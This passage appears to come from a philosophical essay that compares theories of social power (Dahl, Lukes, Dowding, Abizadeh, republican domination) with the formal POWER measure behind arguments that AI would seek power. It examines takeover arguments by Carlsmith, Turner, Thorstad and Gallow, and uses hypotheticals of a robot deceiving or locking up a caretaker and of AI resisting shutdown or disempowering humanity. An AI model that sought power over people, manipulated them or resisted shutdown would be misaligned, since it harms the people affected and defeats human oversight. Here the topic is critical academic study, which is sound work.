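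Dahl's formula gives a different answer for the soldier. If he halts when ordered and would otherwise have walked on, M is close to 1, whatever his reasons. Dahl accepts this because he wants to describe the basic notion behind power, influence, control and authority, and is willing to use these words interchangeably.

### People without a grievance

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in a short 1974 book, reprinted with two new chapters in *Power* (Lukes, 2005), that Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete. He calls Dahl's view one-dimensional because it looks only at who wins open disputes, and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional because it adds control of the agenda. His own third dimension is the power to shape what people want or think possible, so that no dispute arises and nobody has a grievance to suppress. Someone may accept a lowly place because he can imagine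 no alternative or thinks God ordained it. Lukes asks whether getting others to have the desires you want them to have is not "the supreme exercise of power".

Lukes's main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary depended on one, US Steel, which had built the city. According to Crenson, the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue from coming up for years. When campaigners did approach its executives, they agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing. One campaigner later said that "if only there had been a fight," something might have come of it. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders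 in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power.

Lukes places this study on the border between the second and third dimensions, which seems right. The campaigners had a grievance, so Bachrach and Baratz could have found them, but they would have missed any residents whose vague discomfort never turned into a demand. Crenson thought that local institutions could stop discomfort from becoming a demand.

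A clearer case is a member of a low caste who believes the caste system is right. He has no grievance, open or hidden. In their later work, Bachrach and Baratz held that a researcher who finds no conflict must presume that people agree. Lukes thinks such agreement can itself be a product of power.

He also allows that people can exercise power by doing nothing, and without realising it. But they must have been able to know the effects of what they did or failed to do, because he thinks saying that someone has power is partly a way of holding them responsible. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know of the danger, since they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

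### Who knows what someone's real interests are?

If someone else's power can make people want things that are bad for them, their *real interests* can differ from their stated ones. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that this lets a researcher accuse people of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree with the researcher. Raymond Wolfinger's objection was more precise. If a theory predicts that poor people will rebel when left to themselves, and they don't, he saw no way to tell whether someone's power had prevented them or the theory was wrong.

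Lukes replies that every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on what would otherwise have happened. In an open dispute this is easy to infer, because if B wanted to do one thing and A got B to do another, B would presumably have done the first. Where there is no dispute, a researcher has to find other evidence of what B would have done and show how A prevented it. Lukes admits that this is difficult, but the difficulty doesn't mean that no power was exercised.

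What would otherwise have happened can be a poor guide to power even in simple cases. Suppose two managers each threaten to sack a clerk who leaves early, and either threat would be enough to keep him there. If one threat were removed, he would still stay, so each manager's M is 0, even though he stays only because of the threats. Lukes says that both managers exercise power in one sense, though neither changes the result.

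For Gary, East Chicago provides the comparison, and Lukes assumes that people would rather not be poisoned. But he repeatedly adds the condition that cleaner air need not have cost jobs. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that this "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker who puts up with bad air to keep his wages may understand his interests well. Baldwin is right that he is not an example of the third dimension. US Steel may still have power over him, but it would come from his need for the job rather than from confusion about what he wants.

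Lukes says that B must decide what B's real interests are, in conditions free of A's power. Such conditions are rare, so he looks for indirect evidence, for example in periods when the powerful lose control. He cites the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful.

Lukes also looks for evidence in what people do when they get a chance to leave a lowly position. Lower castes in India have often taken up vegetarianism, teetotalism and other Brahmin customs in order to rise in the caste hierarchy. Lukes recognises that this is weak evidence, because people who rise within a hierarchy may well approve of it. He puts more weight on the Untouchables who converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

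Lukes says that evidence of this kind is never conclusive. The conversions show that many Untouchables wanted to leave once they saw a way out, but not what they believed before, since someone who sees no escape may keep quiet without being deceived. The anthropologist James Scott argues that subordinate people are nearly always resisting in disguise, and that their public agreement is mostly an act. Others may comply because they get something in return, or because they would lose too much by rebelling. Lukes accepts that all these things happen and denies only that they explain every case. His position is reasonable, but it makes research hard, because people who have been misled must be distinguished from those who comply out of prudence.

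Lukes also considers a standard that does not depend on what B would choose. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that certain capabilities are central to any human life. On this approach, power is harmful when it restricts those capabilities. Lukes grants that not everyone will be persuaded.

### Baldwin's defence of Dahl

Baldwin thinks that the sequence of one, two and three dimensions rests on a misreading of Dahl. Dahl's *Who Governs?* used six practical measures of influence. Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of them, the count of proposals started or vetoed, and never cited the 1957 article in which Dahl had set out his general concept. That concept is wide enough for all three dimensions. B might do what he otherwise would not because A beat him in a vote, kept his complaint off the agenda or changed what he wanted. Baldwin finds it ironic that people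 call Dahl's view one-dimensional, since Dahl had written about agenda control as early as 1953 and later worked out how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence.

In 2015 Lukes conceded that Dahl's 1957 concept covers the second and third dimensions, but said it was too broad to be what guided the research in New Haven. He argued that a concept of power should tell researchers what to look for. Baldwin answers that research questions can come from anywhere and that a definition only has to pick out its subject. He also thinks power should be defined separately from interests. We can then investigate whether a certain use of power harmed someone's interests, which would be true by definition if harm were part of the concept.

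Baldwin seems right that Dahl's concept was never limited to winning votes. Baldwin is less convincing when he argues that it covers only intended effects because to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. Dahl states in the 1957 article that M, his measure of power, does not depend on what A intends.

The formula also fits the second dimension less easily than the concept does. It compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A doesn't, but the New Haven commission did nothing and US Steel did very little. The mayor and the people of Gary were responding to the reactions they expected. Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to refer to A's preferences, and that Dahl thought the main advantage of the change was that it made anticipated reactions easier to handle. Bachrach and Baratz had found a type of case that the original formula handled badly, even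 if they were wrong about the concept behind it.

### Lukes corrects himself

In 1974 Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By 2005 he thought this was a mistake, because power is a capacity that someone can have without ever exercising it. A person can also be powerful by serving other people's interests, as good teachers and parents do. His 1974 definition described domination, which he now calls "only one species of power".

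He had also assumed that each party has a single set of interests. But even in a marriage, one partner may dominate the other in some matters and not in others, and on some questions their interests may not conflict.

Lukes now defines power as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests, by affecting other people's interests for better or worse, or both. Baldwin objects that this makes power good for its holder by definition, which makes it hard to discuss Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. This seems to be a misreading, since Lukes's definition also covers someone who ruins himself while affecting others. But that doesn't affect Baldwin's more general point that the definition would be simpler if it didn't mention interests.

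In a 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes power over others as the capacity to secure their compliance, whether or not it is good for them. Interests still matter in distinguishing domination from other kinds of power over people. In the 2005 book, domination means power that leaves people less free to live according to their own nature and judgement. The preface also describes a different sense, common among republican philosophers, in which domination is exposure to another person's capacity to interfere at will, whether or not they use it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

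### What POWER would need

These accounts disagree on many points, but all require a second agent. Bachrach and Baratz say that "one cannot have power in a vacuum", and they reject measuring a person's power by how many of his desires he achieves. POWER is defined for a single agent and averages its success over many goals, which makes it close to the measure they reject.

An example from Riker shows how much power-to and power-over can differ. Three people have an equal say in some outcome and no influence on one another. Dahl's measure gives each person zero power over each of the others, while a measure based on the chance of casting the deciding vote gives each person a third.

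POWER also doesn't compare what the second agent does with what it would otherwise have done. Suppose that the caretaker of the robot's house goes home early with probability 0.9 if the robot floods the hall and 0.2 if it doesn't. Dahl's formula, extended to let a robot be A, gives an M of 0.7. Both probabilities could appear in the transition function, but they affect the robot's POWER only through the states it can reach and how likely it is to reach them. If the caretaker were replaced by a door that swung open with the same probabilities and the same consequences for the robot, the robot's POWER would be the same, although it would no longer have power over anyone.

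To apply Lukes's account of power, we would also need to know the caretaker's interests, but the model gives him no reward function. It can represent his going home early, but not whether he wanted to stay, or whether he would have wanted to if the robot had not spent months misleading him about the house.

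## Whether power over others is a form of ability

Suppose the robot floods the hall, causing the caretaker to go home early. The political philosopher Peter Morriss defines power as the capacity to effect outcomes, a definition that Abizadeh treats as typical of the power-to tradition. On this view, the caretaker's departure is an outcome the robot can bring about, just as the wet floor is, so power-over is one kind of power-to.

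### The argument from "can"

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that Dahl's definition of power-over already relies on power-to. Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A *can* get B to do something, and to say that someone can do a thing is to say that he has the power to do it. Parietti concludes that if a supposed power over someone is not the power to do, obtain or prevent anything, it is not power.

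Parietti credits the argument to Morriss and, before him, to Hanna Pitkin. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin thought "power-to" and "power-over" had fundamentally different meanings and that no single account should combine them. In 1974 Lukes objected that defining power as ability hides the conflict between people, which he thought mattered most in the study of power. He later accepted that power-over is a kind of power-to, though it remained the kind that interested him.

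Morriss's side can also point to cases where A changes what B does without exercising power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, borrows an example from Morriss in which a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief who sees it robs him. The thief would not otherwise have done so, which makes Dahl's M positive, but the victim has not exercised power over the thief. A police officer who shows his wallet to trap a known mugger does exercise power, because he gets something he wants by means of what he does. Dahl's formula does not distinguish the two cases because it leaves out what A is trying to achieve.

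A judge is a harder case for the ability view. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, point out that a judge's own wants are supposed to be irrelevant when she sentences a defendant. The defendant, the bailiffs and the prison staff comply because they accept the rules that make someone a judge. If power is the ability to get what one wants, a judge who does the job properly seems to have none. Defenders of Morriss's view can answer that the judge is able to send the defendant to prison, whether or not she wants him there. This answer is adequate, but to explain where her ability comes from, we also have to look at why the bailiffs comply.

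The argument from "can" therefore succeeds in showing that power over others is one kind of ability. But a measure of ability in general need not show how much of that ability is power over people, just as a grocer's total sales don't show how much cheese he sold.

### Does every ability depend on other people?

Some theorists hold the reverse view, that all power-to in society reduces to power-over. The French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that we can speak of the power of laws or institutions only insofar as some people exercise power over others.

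The best argument for this view starts from abilities that seem to involve nobody else. Abizadeh, who rejects the view, grants that in society even the power to lift a boulder depends on other people not being disposed to stop you, as they might be because of property law. A landowner can move the boulders in her field because the police would remove anyone who got in her way, so her ability to move them seems to rest on power over trespassers. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, draws a milder conclusion from the social character of ability. She argues that power-to refers to social relations just as power-over does, so the two are aspects of a single concept of social power.

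In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss accepts that people depend on one another but thinks this is a fact about the world that doesn't affect the concept of power as ability. He also wants a narrower account of power-over and a richer vocabulary for describing power between people.

The castaway who learns to swim supports Morriss, but defenders of the opposing view can set her aside because their claim is about life in society. Their claim has a similar problem there, because abilities in society depend on other people, but sometimes only on their indifference. For example, a woman might move boulders on common land where no law protects her and her neighbours leave her alone because they don't care about boulders. Her ability depends on the neighbours, but she has no power over them and could do nothing if they began to care.

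### Getting what you want without trying

The political theorist Brian Barry would say that the woman with the boulders is partly lucky. In a passage quoted by Lukes and Haglund, he defines luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. An actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful.

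Keith Dowding developed this idea using rational choice theory, which models people as strategic agents with consistent preferences. He distinguishes *outcome power*, the ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about, from *social power*, the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentives. A landlord uses outcome power when he paints his own fence and social power when he offers a tenant a month's free rent to paint it. As Pansardi notes, these are Dowding's names for power-to and power-over, although his social power is narrower than Dahl's because it requires a deliberate change of incentives.

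Dowding tests an agent's power by imagining that everyone else had different preferences, keeping the rest of the world the same, and asking how likely the agent would be to get what it wants if it acted. POWER instead varies the agent's own goals and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed.

A three-member committee shows how the two methods differ. A proposal passes if it gets at least two votes. Anna, one of the members, always votes for the result she wants.

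| The other two votes | Anna wants it to pass | Anna wants it to fail | Share of her two goals she can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for | Succeeds | Fails | 1/2 |
| One for, one against | Succeeds | Succeeds | 1 |
| Both against | Fails | Succeeds | 1/2 |

POWER fixes how the others vote and averages over Anna's goals, so she scores 1 if the others are split and 1/2 if they agree. Dowding's test instead takes one goal at a time and averages over how the others might vote. If each of the two others is equally likely to vote either way, they split half the time and agree on each result a quarter of the time, so Anna gets her way with probability 3/4 whichever result she wants. Under this test, when her colleagues change their minds, her luck and her decisiveness change but her power does not.

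Suppose Anna loses her vote but the proposal still needs two votes to pass. If she wants it to fail, she still gets her way with probability 3/4, because the rules favour the status quo. Dowding's test alone would give her the same score as before, although she can no longer affect the outcome. We see her loss only if we also change her goal. If she wants the proposal to pass, her chance has fallen to 1/4. Along the rows, she now achieves exactly one of her two possible goals however the others vote, so her score is always 1/2.

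POWER has the opposite weakness. Suppose one robot can turn door handles, while another has no hands but has a caretaker who opens any door it approaches. If both can reach the same rooms equally quickly, they have the same POWER. Dowding's test distinguishes them, because the second robot would be stuck if the caretaker no longer wanted to help it.

### The old mafioso and the water supply

Abizadeh thinks that Barry and Dowding classify too much as luck. In one of his cases, a mafia boss is too old to leave his bed or punish anyone. His henchmen have spent so long anticipating his wishes that they can't imagine doing anything else, and they carry them out before he speaks. He gets what he wants without trying, which Barry defines as luck. Abizadeh calls it power, because if the boss wanted something else, his henchmen would do that instead.

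He also describes a public water system that will need no maintenance during his lifetime. It always satisfies his wish for clean water, but if he came to prefer kombucha, he would still get water. He benefits from the system but has no power to secure what he prefers. Abizadeh asks whether the result would follow a change in the agent's own preferences. This test resembles the averaging in POWER, and it gives the right answer in both cases. The old man does have power, but it is fragile, because he would have none left if his henchmen's devotion faded. Dowding's test shows this fragility, while Abizadeh's does not.

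A third case is less convincing. Family ties keep a small businessman from moving away, but hundreds of others can move, and the government keeps corporate taxes low so that they will stay. The immobile businessman gets the low taxes he wants, although his wishes have no effect on the government. Abizadeh still counts this as power because, if businesses came to need a skilled workforce and therefore wanted higher taxes to pay for schools, the businessman would want them too, and the government would raise them.

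In this example, however, everyone's preferences change together. If the immobile businessman alone came to want higher taxes, nothing would happen. His POWER would therefore reflect no influence over taxes, since it is calculated by changing one agent's goal while everyone else behaves as before. It seems more accurate to say that the mobile owners have power as a group and that he benefits from it. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, the title of Dowding's reply to commentators on his work, would suit this case well.

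### Is systematic luck an explanation?

Dowding calls people *systematically lucky* when they regularly get what they want because of their place in society, without having to act. His example is capitalists, who benefit because elected governments can't bear the short-term costs of moving to a socialist economy. He proposes a way to tell this luck from power. If capitalists are only lucky, they will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.

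Lukes and Haglund object to attributing investors' influence to luck. They argue that investors constrain politicians just by going about their business, without campaigning politically, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on investment. The strength of this constraint also varies between countries. Income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia differ from those elsewhere partly because of political choices, and the word "luck" draws attention away from those choices. They add that luck usually means chance or fate, and that appealing to either avoids explaining anything.

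The objection to the word "luck" is the weakest of these, since Dowding says he means something closer to fortune or destiny than to chance, and his explanation relies on the structure of society. In *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003), he defends the idea against Barry, who had come to disagree with him, and argues that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies.

A more important disagreement is about why people fail to get what they want. Dowding warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A group may fail because it is hard to organise. He gives the polluted city of Gary as an example. The remedy was pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would lose jobs by acting alone, but getting them would require cooperation on a much larger scale.

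Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful people often make organising harder, sometimes without intending to, though they agree that nobody should assume the powerful are behind every misfortune. American law gives workers weak protection against being sacked for forming a union. President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. In the American South, racist attitudes stopped white miners on strike from joining with black workers against the mining companies. Because Dowding's test is applied at a single moment, it could correctly show that such a group is weak today, but it cannot show whether someone else's past use of power made it weak.

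### With some people, despite others

Abizadeh defines an agent's social power as its capacity, in a given social setting, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents (such as the helpers the old mafioso needs) and despite the resistance of others (such as a striking miner's opponents). Either group may be empty.

This definition separates three things that people often confuse:

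- A ship's captain slips through a blockade at night. She has *power-despite*, because she reaches port although others try to stop her. The patrols sail exactly as they would have without her, so she has no power over them.
- A piano teacher tells a willing pupil to practise scales, and he does so instead of playing the tunes he had planned. The teacher has *power-over*, but there is no resistance to overcome.
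- Three neighbours push a stalled car off a level crossing. Any two of them could move it, but none could do so alone. Each has *power-with* the others, and nobody is in charge.

Abizadeh blames the confusion of power-over with power-despite on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. If all social power meant overcoming resistance, the neighbours would have no social power.

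The stalled car is also a problem for Dahl. If all three neighbours push, any two of them would have been enough to move the car, so no single push made the difference. Abizadeh, whose own version has three small assassins pushing a car over a cliff, uses a test from legal theory. An action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the result. The first and second neighbours were enough together but not alone, so each contributed. Each of the two managers who threatened the clerk is also a cause under this test, although Dahl's M was 0 for both.

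Power-with and power-over can support each other. Workers who strike together may force an owner to raise wages, and a foreman's power over his crew gets him their help.

Power-with is easy to overlook in voting. Suppose that in a town of 100 voters, the same 60 always outvote the same 40. Everyone has one vote, so if we average over all the ways the others might vote, everyone has equal power. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that the usual defence of majority rule leaves out the power of numbers and so can't explain the inequality that such permanent minorities face. No member of the 60 commands anybody, but together they decide every vote. Barry's definitions would count each of the 60 as lucky, which is true of each voter alone but explains little about the group.

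In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all power social. If the formula requires neither helpers nor resisters, it seems to cover a castaway's ability to swim. Abizadeh does specify a social setting, but then the setting makes the power social, and mentioning helpers and resisters adds nothing in the castaway's case. Kolodny proposes replacing the resisters with "patients", the people the outcome affects. This is useful because someone can suffer from another's power without resisting it or obeying an order, as people do in Minsky's example, where a machine turns their planet into computers.

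### The kind master

Modern republican philosophers, who hold that a free person is one without a master, are concerned with a kind of power-over that its holder may never use. Abizadeh summarises their idea of domination as arbitrary power over others. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that another person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the will of the person interfering, who is not forced to consider the other's interests. Frank Lovett puts more weight on dependence in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them, and that they are more dependent when the relationship is harder to leave.

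Suppose a kind master never interferes with his slave. The slave chooses his own work, travels where he likes and keeps what he earns. But the master could end all this tomorrow without answering to anyone, so by either definition he dominates the slave.

A kind master may not be exercising control over his slave at all, although people can exercise control while doing nothing. In one of Abizadeh's examples, a farmer with a rainmaking machine plans to switch it on if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves the machine off, but Abizadeh thinks she has still exercised power because her plan ensured rain either way. A master who watches his slave and would step in at the first sign of disobedience is like the farmer. The kind master has no such plan, but his slave is still at his mercy. People can also interfere with others without dominating them. A tax inspector interferes with people all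 the time, but she does not dominate them if the law limits what she can take and they can challenge her decisions in court.

Domination also differs from being more capable. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master. A heavyweight boxer could easily injure his neighbour, but he doesn't dominate him if the police and courts would reliably stop or punish an attack. If they stopped protecting the neighbour, the boxer would dominate him without having become any stronger.

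The philosopher John Stuart Mill was in something like the kind master's position. He deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but, as Abizadeh notes, he could not free her from it without a change in the law.

A measure of the slave's own abilities could fail to show that he is dominated, because his POWER may be as high as a free man's if the model treats the master's kindness as a fixed part of the environment. Dowding's test does detect the domination, since the slave could lose everything if the master's wishes changed. But failing that test is not enough for domination. Someone who relies on a friend for a lift to work would also lose it if the friend changed his mind, but she could take the bus, and the friend has no power to stop her.

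## From open options to domination: the argument examined

Arguments that capable machines would come to dominate people often begin with the claim that such machines would keep their options open. Authors rarely spell out the steps in between, but they could go like this:

1. For most goals, an agent does best by moving to states where it has more POWER.
2. An agent with more POWER has more control over its environment.
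3. The environment contains people and the things they need.
4. An agent that controls people, or the things they need, has power over them.
5. Therefore, for most goals, an agent does best by gaining power over people.

The theorems about average optimal value support the claim about most goals, in their special sense of "most" and with exceptions such as the teleporter. It is also hard to deny that the environment contains people, or that controlling a man's food supply gives an agent power over him. But "more control over its environment" means only that the agent can do better on average across many goals, so it doesn't follow that the agent controls any particular thing it didn't control before. For example, a woman who learns Portuguese can do more in the world, but she gains no control over her neighbour's dog, even though the dog is part of the world.

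### Seeking power over humans

One way to bring people into the argument is to mention them in a premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument that ends in catastrophe by 2070. He thought this outcome was about 5% likely in 2021 and more than 10% likely a year later. In his summary, the fourth premise is that some misaligned systems (roughly, systems whose goals lead them to do things nobody intended) "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways".

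In his full statement of the premise, he leaves out the words "over humans" and describes the systems as seeking power in unintended ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. In a footnote, he defines "power" as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, and refers readers to Turner's work for a formal version. He mentions humans again in the fifth premise, where this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

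Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking". His list of things a power-seeking system might do includes manipulating politics and overpowering people, which take something from others, but also making backup copies of itself, which need not.

He links having options to having power over people by assuming that the systems have goals people would object to, that they understand what they would gain from power over humans, and that the humans try to stop them. He treats the claim that such systems would seek power by default as empirical, which means it could be false if training makes them avoid plans to seek power.

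His evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored by staying out of sight and the seekers by spotting them, and neither team scored for touching anything. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away, though they had no direct use for them, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. The hiders' control did take options away from the seekers, but the designers had given the two teams opposite goals. Carlsmith's argument is much stronger than the five steps above because it also assumes a conflict, which explains why an agent seeking options would target people's options in particular.

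### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The year before, Turner had proposed his own link between options and harm in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is something that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. A goal is aligned if every policy that is best for a sufficiently patient agent pursuing it does what people want.

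The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-term ability to get what they want remains fairly high while they still control the future. The second is that the only realistic reason for an agent to take that control away is to gain power for its own goal.

TurnTrout lists several exceptions to the conjecture. If the best policy for some goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal of hurting people leads to catastrophe, but not because the agent seeks power. An AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war by accident. He considers only a single clever AI acting on the world, not what might happen if many people deployed similar systems. The conjecture concerns agents with goals in the real world or somewhere comparably complex, so it doesn't cover a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

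Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the sentence has a strong and a weak reading. On the weak reading, which he took to be the intended one, if the best policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. He worried that people would accept the weak reading and then draw conclusions that need the strong one, on which unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe. Only the strong reading would help the five-step argument, because the weak one leaves open how often catastrophes happen.

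The post also explains why power-seekers would clash. Ogre and Giant each want as much power as possible. Having the same reward function doesn't make them allies, just as wanting all the coffee doesn't make two people allies. Ogre needs resources for most of the things it might want to do, and Giant is guarding them, so Ogre could do more if Giant were gone. TurnTrout grants that most agents don't want power above everything else, but thinks they would still clash because the same competition for resources "usually applies". This is plausible when the resources are scarce and both agents can use them. If Ogre can find what it needs in a valley that Giant has no use for, it can gain power and leave Giant alone.

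Turner and colleagues were more cautious in 2021, when they admitted that they could not yet say when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others. The earlier experiments they cite don't show this either. In two-player games, an agent that tries to minimise a human's empowerment (the older measure, based on how many states someone could reach) behaves like an enemy, and an agent that tries to maximise it behaves helpfully. But in both cases the programmers had made the human's empowerment part of the agent's objective, which isn't true of an agent that seeks only its own POWER.

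### People inside the transition function

The gap is not surprising, because the model's transition function has no input for anyone's actions but the agent's. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the ghosts hunt the player, but in the model they are only part of the rule for what follows each move. To find a ghost's POWER, we would need a second model, with the ghost as the agent and the player's behavior in the transition function.

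People's help and resistance therefore enter the model as probabilities. Suppose the robot is in the corridor and can always get into the library, but the caretaker tries to keep it out of the kitchen. When it heads for the kitchen, it gets in with probability p, and otherwise he steers it into the library. If the library is worth L and the kitchen K, heading for the kitchen is worth L + p(K − L) on average, so the robot tries it only when K is larger than L. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 + p/6, which is 2/3 if the caretaker never interferes, 7/12 if he succeeds half the time and 1/2 if he always succeeds.

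Now suppose he succeeds half the time, and the robot finds a way to raise p to 1. It could wait until he falls asleep, offer to polish his boots if he leaves it alone, or lock him in the closet. If it can then enter either room freely, its POWER rises from 7/12 to 2/3 in all three cases, even though the caretaker loses nothing by sleeping, gains clean boots from the bargain, and loses nearly everything if he is locked in the closet.

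### Two settlers

POWER describes one agent at a time, so we need to calculate it separately for each party to see how it relates to power over others. Two settlers, A and B, are each choosing a site for a permanent home. Each can reach two sites in one step, and neither can reach the other's. If the values of the sites are independent and uniform, the n/(n + 1) rule gives each settler a POWER of 2/3. B is equally likely to prefer either of his sites, x and y, so he goes to x with probability 1/2.

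There are at least four ways for A's position to improve:

- **A new site.** A clears a path to an empty valley and now has three sites to choose from. B still has two.
- **A taken site.** A seizes y from B, so she has three sites and he has only x.
- **Shaped wants.** A persuades B, by flattery and invented stories about y, that he wants to live at x. He could still go to either.
- **Permission.** A acquires a gate on the road to y. She can close it whenever she likes, but she never does.

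Dahl's M is the difference A can make to the probability that B goes to x.

| Situation | A's POWER | B's POWER | Dahl's M |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A new site | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A taken site | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shaped wants | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Permission | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A's POWER rises to 3/4 whether she clears a path or robs B, so the figure alone doesn't show whether B lost anything. When A shapes B's wants, she gains power over him in Dahl's sense, even though neither settler's POWER changes. A change in POWER and a gain in power over someone can therefore each occur without the other.

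The figure for shaped wants assumes that we still average over B's original range of goals. If we instead use the goals he has now, and A has made him certain to value x at 1 and y at 0, his POWER is 1, the highest possible. The victim of the manipulation would then seem better off than a free man. Lukes had this kind of case in mind with his third dimension of power, and POWER handles it badly with either set of goals.

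In the permission case, B's POWER is 2/3 only because the calculation holds A's conduct fixed. If the road to y is closed with probability q by the time B sets out, B's POWER averages 2/3 − q/6. When A is certain to leave the gate open, q is 0 and B's POWER stays at 2/3. If there is no gate but floods close the road half the time, B's POWER averages 7/12. B therefore has less POWER when he faces floods than when A is certain to leave the gate open, although only A dominates him. A dominates B because A could close the road at will, but B's POWER depends on how likely the road is to close.

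The table shows only where each settler ends up, but a state is supposed to describe the whole world. If we also count the position of the gate, A has four possible outcomes (two sites, each with the gate open or closed), and her POWER rises to 4/5. This fits the conclusion that power over others is a kind of ability. But a gate on an empty field would also raise her POWER to 4/5, because the rule depends only on how many outcomes she has, not on whether any of them matters to somebody else.

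### How far would an agent go?

Even if power over people would help an agent, the agent might not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

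Thorstad wants money because it would help with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs agents that lack such concerns or give more weight to the gain.

He thinks Turner and colleagues' results instead suggest that a machine already trying to disempower humanity would resist attempts to switch it off. This would help explain why people could not easily stop it, but not why it would try to disempower them in the first place.

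Thorstad considers two ways to argue from the theorems to disempowerment. The first is that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, including those that people could use to close those options. He answers that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that an agent that keeps its options open is, by definition, seeking power. He answers that power in this sense is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and that an agent could seek it in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He adds that POWER matches none of the three notions of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes.

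This seems right about the theorems. The bank example is less persuasive as a guide to machines, because Thorstad already cares about the people he would be robbing. An agent whose goal gives no weight to people could have reason to harm them for even a small gain, without being hostile to them.

Thorstad doubts that people will build agents with such goals. A system that slightly overvalues futures in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model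 can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a difficult task on its own.

### Would a world without people hold more options?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

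Gallow argues that futures without people might contain very few choices for Sia, since "other deliberative agents tend to force more decisions". For example, a chess player who murders her opponent has no more moves to think about. Gallow is replying to the argument that Sia would have more choices without people because they might switch her off.

He also points out that a bias towards choices that *might* lead to more choices is not a bias towards safety. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias favours roulette, because only roulette can lead to further choices. We therefore can't assume that Sia would get rid of people to protect herself.

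A bias toward an act also doesn't make that act likely. Gallow says that people who have to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are not likely to pick either.

He also shows that if Sia's desires are random and she has n options, she chooses each of them with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided she can care about which option she takes as well as what comes of it. With three options the minimum is 1/4, which would be horrifying if one of them were to exterminate humanity. With ten options it is only 1/512. The minimum depends heavily on how finely we divide up the options, so it isn't a forecast, but the result does show that random desires would be a poor safeguard.

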